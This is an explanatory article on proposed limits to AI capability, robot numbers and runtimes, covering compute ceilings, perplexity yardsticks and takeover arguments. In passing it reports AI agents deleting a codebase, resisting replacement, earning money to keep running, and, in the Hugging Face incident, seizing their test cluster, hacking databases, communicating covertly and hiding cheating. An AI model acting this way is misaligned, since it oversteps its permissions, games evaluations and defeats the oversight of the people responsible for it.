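# Limiting what AI and robots can do, how many are built and how long they run

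## What limits are proposed, and why?

Most rules about artificial intelligence and robots govern how people use the machines, but a smaller group of proposals would restrict the machines themselves. Some would limit what a system can do, or how much it can do without a person's approval. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposed a legal ceiling of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (FLOP) on the computation behind any AI model's output. That was more than any developer had then used to train a model. Other proposals would limit how many machines exist, as some authorities already do by capping the number of driverless vehicles on their roads. The rest would limit how long a machine runs, so that it stops at a point fixed in advance unless someone renews it. The laws of war already require some land mines to self-destruct after a set time.

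Those existing rules cover narrow machines. A ceiling on general AI models is still under debate. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability.

### Capability, autonomy and generality

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, classifies AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without a person's approval. Generality is the range of tasks it can do. Intelligence, or capability, is how well it performs tasks, regardless of who starts or supervises the work. A robotic lawn mower, for example, has autonomy but little generality, because it can work all afternoon unsupervised but can only mow. The initials of the three properties spell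 AGI, the usual abbreviation for artificial general intelligence, and Aguirre reserves the full sense of that term for a system with all three at or above the level of top human experts.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sets a threshold for each property. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't deliberately trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts on the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

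The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, repeats the scheme. Its examples are the lawn mower and a self-driving car (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability | Classified by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low | Bengio and colleagues |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High | Bengio and colleagues |
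| GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model | Low | High | Low | Future of Life Institute |
| Future self-driving car that outperforms any human driver | High | Low | High | Bengio and colleagues |
| o3, a later OpenAI model with expert-level reasoning | Low | High | High | Future of Life Institute |

Bengio and colleagues rate the danger of losing control of even a superb self-driving car as negligible, because its abilities are narrow. Fear of a machine takeover is therefore not a good reason to cap the number of robotaxis, though a government may have other good reasons to do so.

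The Future of Life Institute proposes that regulators base a system's requirements on how many of the three properties it has to a high degree. A system with none faces no requirements, and a system with one must undergo safety audits before release. With two, the developer must register the system before training it and then show quantitatively that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. With all three, the developer needs government approval before training and a mathematical proof, before release, that the system meets its specification and stays controllable. The only outright cap on capability is a ban on systems that use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation, which would last until governments agree internationally to lift it.

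Aguirre concedes that counting properties is crude. Pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and a very general, very capable system may be easy to make autonomous. The count is also a better guide to the risk of losing control than to the risk of misuse. An expert system for virology could score low because it is narrow and passive, yet Aguirre thinks it probably belongs in a higher tier. The three documents are not independent endorsements, since the institute and its co-founder published within a month of each other, and Bengio and colleagues took their diagram from Aguirre's essay. The paper by Bengio and colleagues is also a research agenda, which covers techniques for limiting each property but does not propose a ceiling.

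### Loss of control, and displacement

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as advanced AI systems operating outside human control, with no clear way for people to regain it. People might cede control passively, or systems might undermine it in pursuit of their own goals. The relevant abilities include evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing resources, and carrying out cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues judge that current systems do not have enough of these abilities for a full loss of control, but cite evidence that systems already use the ones they have in certain scenarios, for example to avoid being replaced.

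Aguirre goes further and argues that nobody could control a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. He starts with a chief executive, who can steer a large company without following everything that happens in it, and then imagines everyone else in the company working a hundred times faster. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory, which holds roughly that a controller needs as many "knobs and dials" as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. Aguirre thinks this makes the impossibility of control close to a mathematical fact, though he acknowledges in a footnote that the formal results are less thorough and less vetted than results in pure mathematics.

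That admission weakens the claim considerably. Executives manage companies with far fewer controls than there are things in a company that can vary, because coarse control is often good enough, and Ashby's law does not specify how coarse is too coarse. The point about speed seems stronger, because a supervisor who is a hundred times slower than the system will learn of most decisions after they have taken effect.

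The second fear is that AI will replace human workers on a large scale, even if it does what it is told. Aguirre argues that companies building AGI want a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, which they would capture by replacing paid human labour. The Future of Life Institute points to OpenAI's own definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Aguirre expects that automating most cognitive jobs in a short period would upend institutions as well as livelihoods and concentrate power in the few companies that run the systems.

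The European Parliament observed in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) that employment had risen persistently through 200 years of technological development, but warned that lower-skilled jobs in labour-intensive sectors were more exposed to automation. A case for limits based on job losses therefore has to rest largely on the claim that this time machines would take over many kinds of work at once, faster than people could move to new ones.

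The fear of losing jobs and the fear of losing control of AI call for different limits. Ten thousand narrow robots in warehouses could put many people out of work without threatening human control, and a cap on numbers would address those job losses. One general model in a data centre could be dangerous before it had put anyone out of work. A ceiling on capability might reduce that danger a lot, while a cap on numbers would do little.

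### How a limit differs from alignment and from an off switch

Alignment means making an AI system behave as people intend and, more ambitiously, giving it the goals and values they intend. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers mostly work on behaviour, because it is still unclear what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have. Aguirre divides the task into working out what people want, building systems that reliably act on it, and making those systems value it rather than just act as if they do. Limiting what a system can do avoids most of this work, because a system that can only mow lawns cannot empty a bank account, whatever its goals.

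Aguirre also argues that many dangers would remain even if alignment were completely solved. Perfectly obedient superhuman AI could still concentrate power in the hands of its owners and spread the ability to make weapons. It could also provoke a war if one state believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. People who accept this reasoning want limits even on machines that do exactly what their owners ask.

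An off switch helps only if someone notices that something has gone wrong, has the authority to stop the machine, and reaches it in time. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent (a system that plans and acts over many steps with little or no human oversight) that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. A switch would have helped only if somebody had used it before the deletion finished. "Sandboxing", which restricts what an agent can access, could have blocked access to the codebase from the start.

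Sandboxing limits autonomy. Bengio and colleagues describe limiting generality through "machine unlearning", in which developers suppress a model's abilities in chosen dangerous fields such as biological weapons, although nobody has yet made the suppression robust. They also suggest limiting capability by matching the system's strength to the difficulty and danger of the job, since people ask AI many simple questions that do not need the strongest model available. These engineering choices are far more modest than a worldwide ceiling, and a developer can adopt them without a treaty.

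In practice the categories overlap. The Future of Life Institute wants systems in its third tier to have a kill switch that nobody can remove, in addition to the cap on computation. Aguirre describes AI chips that would run only a licensed amount of computation before needing fresh permission, so a model would stop unless a regulator renewed its licence. This kind of off switch comes close to a limit on the model's lifespan.

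### From Blade Runner to the call for a pause

The best-known lifespan limit comes from the film *Blade Runner* (1982), in which the Nexus-6 replicants, bioengineered humanoids who can have superhuman strength, live for four years. In the sequel, *Blade Runner 2049* (2017), a newer line has open-ended lifespans but cannot disobey human orders, so the manufacturers have replaced the lifespan limit with something like alignment.

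An early formal discussion among scientists began in 2008, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. The AAAI asked the panel to reflect on guidelines for research and on policies that might constrain autonomous systems. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975, after halting certain experiments on recombinant DNA, and had drawn up guidelines for continuing the work.

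Accounts of the 2009 meeting differ in how much alarm they report. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) described a debate over whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control, and worry about jobs. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who organised the meeting, was looking for ways to guide research, and one possibility was to confine some of it to a high-security laboratory. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported overall scepticism about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The chairs wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and they proposed no moratorium. They explained that biologists in 1975 had suddenly gained the power to alter genes, whereas AI researchers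 openly described their own progress as somewhat disappointing.

Part of the panel's comfort came from the slow pace of the field. Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that members had felt no great urgency and had thought the warnings from outside the field perhaps "over-hyped". By then a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

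In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose civil-law rules for robots. EU Reporter (2017) put the vote at 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, but the Parliament's own summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. The Commission could decline if it gave its reasons. Members wanted an EU-wide register of advanced robots, limited to categories where registration was necessary, so that people could trace a robot and the fund that would pay for any damage it did. They also held that robots should complement people rather than replace them, and that humans must have control over intelligent machines "at all times".

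The resolution adopted by the European Parliament sets neither a fixed lifespan for robots nor a cap on their numbers, and it includes kill switches as advice to designers in an annex. Press coverage made the plan sound stricter. A month before the vote, CNN's *Killing the immortal* reported that lawmakers had proposed mandatory kill switches, under a headline about the life span of robots. The register is the part of the plan most relevant to later proposals, because a government cannot enforce a cap on robots without counting them. Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University, told CNN that having kill switches was a "no-brainer" but that it was unclear who would control them, an objection that still applies to switches of every kind.

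In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause, for at least six months, experiments that would scale up the size and general capabilities of the most powerful AI models. More than 20,000 people signed it, according to the institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). The letter in effect proposed a capability ceiling, to be lifted once laboratories had protocols that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The institute feared disrupted labour markets, cheaper weapons and systems that pursue goals of their own, and it wanted to give governments time to catch up. Since the laboratories might ignore the request, it also advised governments to make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a risk assessment. The laboratories did carry on, and Aguirre's ceiling of 2025 relies on computing power and the law rather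 than on their consent.

### What a limit would bind in December 2026

Most robots are still built for a narrow range of tasks. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) places today's self-driving cars, drones and humanoid robots between rigid industrial automation and fully general agents. A limit on general capability would not affect most of these machines for now, while a production cap or a fixed lifespan would affect them directly.

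For AI models, by contrast, a limit meant for future systems may already apply to existing ones. When the Future of Life Institute drew up its tiers in February 2025, it put o3 in the second because the model was general and capable but not strongly autonomous. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems have since become more general, capable and autonomous. Users can give agents control of a browser or a whole computer, and some agents have earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. The best agents now seem to meet all three of the institute's thresholds. Read literally, its standards would require developers to prove mathematically that these agents are controllable. Bengio and colleagues find that established evaluation methods cannot give even high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks, so adopting the standards today would take existing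 products off the market. Aguirre warned in 2025 that such a rollback is exceedingly difficult once a system is in use. It is even harder for open-weight models, because downloaded copies cannot be recalled. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models trail the leading closed models by only 3 to 12 months.

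## Why prefer weaker machines to safer strong ones?

Developers say they can't yet make powerful AI safe. If they could, there would be little reason to keep it off the market. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Scientist Warns AI Could Outpace Human Control, Calls for Slowdowns*.

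That reason to wait applies only until somebody solves alignment. Some advocates want a capability ceiling, a level that developers may not exceed, even if alignment is solved. Others think slower progress is valuable in itself, whatever goals the machines have.

### Aligned but beyond understanding

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman say they think even a perfectly aligned system could end up outside human control. They believe AI should empower people and leave them in charge of their own future, and they see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. In a post the same day, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that AI systems "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond our control.

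The reasoning seems to be that controlling a system requires someone who can judge its proposals and refuse the bad ones. If nobody can follow the system's reasons, people can still refuse, but they have no grounds to. They could lose control even if the system never resisted them, because once it had been right so often that they stopped checking, their approval would be a formality.

Altman and Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosening these limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They also propose requiring developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, they would look mainly at whether people can still monitor what a model does, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Their preferred yardstick is perplexity, a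 measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations.

Pachocki had proposed a way to put this into practice a week earlier. According to Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), each laboratory would adopt the common limits for itself and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

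*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. They leave society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The phrase "relative to people" is also ambiguous. If human ability includes what people can do with AI assistance, every new generation of AI raises the limit for the next one. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

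*People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary by Stephen Downes (2026) that takes its title from the statement, called the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This seems too harsh on the second principle. A limit that lifts only after a developer has demonstrated its safeguards could remain in force for years if the demonstration were difficult and somebody else judged it. But Altman and Brockman name no judge, so each laboratory would decide for itself when it had passed.

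*Governance of superintelligence*, a post by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, argued that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to prevent the creation of superintelligence, because the benefits were too attractive, the cost of building it was falling every year, and the number of builders was growing. Stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, they wrote, and even that might fail. A shared limit on AI capability faces the same obstacles for as long as it is in force.

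A deeper objection is that people would lose little by giving up control to a system that wanted exactly what they want. Some people in the field accept this. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should hand control to some all-powerful AI, and cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Williams and Teslo both criticize the view, which is a reason to treat the figure with caution. For a supporter of handover, limiting AI gives up enormous benefits to keep control with people, who would use it less well than the machine.

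Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects handover in a statement quoted in full in thezvi's blog post *Being Against Handoverism*. He compares it to autocracy, whose advocates have promised faster and better decisions since ancient times. He argues that even if they were right, nobody should trade legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency. His argument will persuade people who already value self-government for its own sake.

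A more practical reply is that people cannot know a system is perfectly aligned unless they understand it at least well enough to check its goals, so they would have to take the alignment of an incomprehensible system on trust. This reply seems stronger, but it makes the case for a ceiling depend on verification. If researchers found a way to check the goals of a system whose reasoning they could not otherwise follow, much of that case would disappear.

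### Forbidding only the combination

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre is less worried about capability alone than about capability combined with autonomy and generality, the combination he argues makes humans so effective and so different from existing software. If a system lacks one of these properties, a person still has to supply it. For example, a highly capable general system that never acts on its own needs somebody to give it tasks and use its answers, while a highly capable autonomous system with a single skill needs people for everything else.

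On this view, it should be enough to forbid systems that have all three properties to a high degree. Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" and expects them to transform medicine, accelerate science and improve education. Developers could join tools together into larger systems, provided that people oversaw the whole. Anyone who built the full combination would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they hadn't been careless. Developers of more limited systems would get safe harbours from this liability, which would give companies a financial reason to leave one property out. Aguirre accepts that humanity might one day lift the ban and build more independent systems, but only after it has the science and the institutions to do so safely.

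This proposal is more definite than Altman and Brockman's, and it would leave many useful products unrestricted. But Aguirre concedes that a general and very capable system may be easy to make autonomous. A customer who buys a model that only answers questions can turn it into an agent by writing a short program that feeds each answer back to it as its next instruction.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who are sceptical of restrictions on models, make a similar point about misuse in *At a glance*, a guide to their essays. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Autonomy, like misuse, depends heavily on what people connect to the model. If people are allowed to join tools together, the line is even harder to enforce, because a planner, a programmer and a web browser could each be legal on their own.

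Competition also pushes companies to supervise AI less. A company whose staff approve every step will usually be slower than a rival whose agents don't wait for approval. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by thezvi, observed that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original goals, because doing so has been the best predictor of success in recent decades. If that is right, companies will not keep supervising their AI tools without legal pressure.

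Aguirre would probably agree, since he wants governments to impose the restrictions. Strict liability could apply to the customer who assembled the forbidden combination as well as the company that sold the parts. But it deters only people a court can find and who can afford to pay, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Aguirre also proposes a ceiling on computation, which suggests that he doesn't rely only on banning the combination.

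### Why sudden shifts in power make bargains fail

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies the political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model of war to humans and AI systems. He assumes that the AI systems have goals that conflict with human ones, can anticipate what others will do, and have roughly human-level power.

In this model, two sides dispute a pot of resources, and fighting destroys part of it. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot. Each side can then expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 0.4. Such a division always exists if the two sides agree about the odds. Goldstein argues that wars still happen mainly because the sides disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep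 a bargain.

Growth in AI capability damages trust even if everyone is honest about their strength today. A bargain reflects the balance of power at the time. Once AI systems become stronger, they can demand better terms, even if they promised not to. People who foresee this may prefer to fight while they are still likely to win. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and some scholars' argument that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from gaining on it.

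In a simple example with illustrative numbers, the sides divide a pot worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner keeps both pots. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. Both sides know the odds and value the two periods equally, and neither can commit in advance to a division of the second pot. Humans would win a war with probability 0.9 in the first period, but only 0.3 if they waited until the second.

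If humans fight now, they can expect 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole pot, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, the AI side could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting and will accept nothing less, so humans get at most 0.4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.4 to humans, so they attack, even though the war destroys a total of 0.4 that the two sides could have shared.

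If a cap on AI progress keeps the humans' later chance of winning at 0.6, the AI side can expect only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from a later war, which leaves up to 0.7 for humans. Peace is then worth up to 1.7 to the humans, more than the 1.6 they expect from fighting, so a deal is possible. The same holds for any later chance of winning above 0.5.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the humans' chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over three periods instead of two, passing through 0.6, fighting at once is worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Peace is also worth up to 2.4, because humans could take the whole pot in each of the first two periods and 0.4 in the third. They end up just as weak as in the faster decline, but they no longer gain by attacking.

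| Case | Humans' chance of winning, by period | Value to humans of fighting now | Most that peace can give them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.9, 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Cap on progress | 0.9, 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Same fall, spread over three periods | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| No cap, but war costs each side 0.2 per period | 0.9, 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Goldstein therefore recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. He also wants to rule out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds up the next. His argument gives no reason to object to very capable AI that arrives gradually.

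Fast shifts look more plausible now than they once did. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member who until this year was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

The bargaining argument has several weaknesses, some of which Goldstein acknowledges. It doesn't apply to AI that is vastly stronger than humanity, because such a system would lose almost nothing by fighting. Goldstein compares this to people stepping on anthills. The argument therefore applies only to a middle range of power, and rapid progress might take AI through that range quickly.

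A cap is also hard to negotiate with the AI systems themselves. Once they are strong enough to bargain, accepting a cap means agreeing to be weaker than they would otherwise become, and Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, so people would have to impose the cap on developers before then. Even that might not work as planned, because models sometimes gain abilities suddenly as developers add data and computation. A government that slowed the growth of computation could aim for 0.6 and get 0.3. If people merely doubted that the cap would hold, they would have the same reason to attack as if it didn't exist.

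The example also depends heavily on its numbers. With no cap, humans have no reason to attack if they think their present chance of winning is below 0.8. Increasing the losses from war can also have the same effect as a cap, as the last row of the table shows. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that both sides would lose valuable trade by fighting. The argument is a reasonable case that slowing down could help, but it gives little indication of how likely such a war is.

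### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, to restrictions on what AI can do. They present AI as a technology comparable to electricity or the internet, which can transform society without being anything like a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected part of today's defences and say it must become central. They expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve.

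This approach has two advantages. A hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whether the attacker used a weak model, a strong one, one trained in secret or none at all. The approach also doesn't require anyone to decide which level of capability is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, and if they are right, there is no natural place to put a ceiling.

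Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a related case. Its two authors disclaim any expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones. They have found that new risks usually resemble old ones, and that the necessary measures are less sweeping than alarmed people suppose. They discuss the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but accept that the agents communicated covertly, broke instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. These actions are good reasons to limit a system whether or not it has a will of its own.

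The main reply to the resilience argument is that resilience takes time. Slow organisations may delay the benefits of AI, but they also have to install the backups and repair the software, and attackers don't need to wait for them. If capabilities improve quickly, defences could fall further behind each year, and a limit on the rate of progress would give them time to catch up.

Resilience also requires that something be left to recover, so it suits cyberattacks and fraud much better than a permanent loss of control. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such probabilities too unreliable to inform policy. They are right that the number is a judgement, and it would be a mistake to base a precise ceiling on it, but an unreliable estimate isn't evidence that the risk is small.

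A government could both build resilience and limit AI and robots, and for most purposes it probably should. The two policies conflict when the limits take away tools that defenders need.

### Weak defenders and strong attackers

If careful developers stop at a ceiling and others do not, the careful ones may have to defend themselves with inferior systems. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants to avoid this. In thezvi's summary of his plan, people would use AI to monitor and control other AI, and would keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones so that the misaligned ones could not become capable enough to endanger the world. A ceiling that applied only to aligned systems would erode that lead. However, thezvi adds that the plan would itself require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or implement one.

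The risk of theft is a reason to cap development instead of release, since nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano warns that laboratories are not secure enough to build a very powerful system and then hold it back. The system could leak, or somebody could steal it or the methods for building it. The thief would then have a stronger system than anyone who had respected a ban on using it. Christiano would pause progress in the algorithms behind the most advanced AI until security and alignment are ready.

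Supporters of a ceiling can answer that it should apply to everyone. Altman and Brockman want shared rules partly so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind, and OpenAI says its temporary pause in September came at a "real competitive cost". If every developer observed the limit, defenders would not face systems stronger than their own. Aguirre's proposal would also leave defenders better equipped than a general ceiling would, because it permits very capable narrow tools. A program that only found and repaired security flaws could be as good at that job as any attacker's system.

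Defenders who rely on weaker machines might still lose. An attacker with an autonomous, general system could switch from hacking to fraud or persuasion within minutes, while the defenders' staff were still deciding which tool to use. A laboratory that stops on its own also gives up the chance to build better defences while its least careful rival keeps improving.

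## How would a ceiling on capability be measured?

Enforcing a ceiling on capability requires a way to tell whether a model is above it. Nobody can measure capability directly, so every proposal relies on a proxy. The four main proxies are the computation used to train a model, how well the model predicts text, its test scores, and the length of the tasks it can finish.

These numbers become available at different times. Before starting a training run, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will take, and can watch the prediction score during the run. Test scores and task lengths exist only once there is a model to test, and by then somebody could already steal it.

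| Yardstick | What it counts | When the number is available | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Before training | Anyone with full records of the chips and how long they ran |
| Perplexity | How well the model predicts text it has not seen | During training | Anyone with access to the unfinished model and an agreed test text |
| Test scores | Correct answers, or an index built from many tests | After training | Anyone who can run the model at its strongest settings |
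| Time horizon | Length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time | After training, once people have timed the tasks | Testers with private tasks and records of human attempts |

### Training compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates training compute from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data:

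Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training data would need about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that this is just below 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold at which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose safety duties on developers. Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a training run about eleven times as large. His second cap, 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a system in operation, is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

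Compute is an attractive measure because it is a physical quantity that a developer can calculate in advance. But it measures what goes into a model, and better algorithms produce more capability from the same amount. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a fixed cap would, after three years, allow capability that would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to lower a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP to about 3.7 × 10²⁵ after three years and 1.4 × 10²⁴ after six.

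The rate may now be much higher. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracked Anthropic's progress with an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025 the scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The index doesn't directly measure algorithmic efficiency, and the finding covers only one company. As a rough illustration, if the threefold yearly gain had sped up in the same proportion, it would now be 3^1.9, or about eightfold. After three years, a fixed compute cap would then allow as much as a cap more than 500 times higher allows today.

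Recent models show how outdated a compute threshold can become. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Some took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Aguirre's ceiling would not have stopped any of these models. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could possibly stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research.

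Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish says the higher threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He also expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. The threshold determines which developers have safety duties and isn't a ceiling on capability, but it would likewise become less effective as training efficiency improves. A tenfold cut would offset about two years of improvement if efficiency triples each year, or about thirteen months if it grows eightfold each year.

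A developer can also stay under a cap by moving computation out of the training run that the cap measures. It can use a lot of computation on experiments to find a better training method. It can have a large model write training data for a smaller one, which picks up some of the larger model's ability, or it can let the finished model compute for longer on each question. Aguirre's cap could include some of this computation because it covers the computation behind a model's output, not just a single run. But an auditor would have to trace where all the training data came from, including data bought from other companies.

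A cap would last longer if it also held back the research that makes training more efficient. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined whether a cap would do this. He catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. All were used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their direct predecessors. For each one, he added up the computation used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

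Many important ideas took little computation to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer, the 2017 design that most language models still use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, 25 million times less than Aguirre's ceiling. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides training among many chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

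Barnett then calculated how many of the innovations various caps would have ruled out. Capping total operations at the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably have to combine them with other measures such as legal restrictions.

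Barnett's figures for the computation behind each innovation may be too low, because he counted only the experiments in the final papers. That leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that an idea held up at scale. But researchers under a cap would also find ways to use less computation. He left out closed models and everything after pretraining, and counted every innovation equally, so half the innovations may not mean half the progress. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median would be around 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap at that level might slow research. Aguirre's ceiling is a thousand times higher. A cap high enough to allow today's commercial models would hardly slow the research that makes the cap less effective.

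### Perplexity

Perplexity measures what training has achieved, so better algorithms can't erode it in the same way. A tester gives the model a text it hasn't seen and records, for each token, the probability p that the model had assigned to the token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms is the cross-entropy loss, and perplexity follows from it:

Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

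Perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had split its probability equally among four tokens each time. A better model that gave each token in the text a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki proposed this yardstick on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published the losses of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on its internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, transformative abilities appeared in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. The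 drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 corresponds to a drop in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

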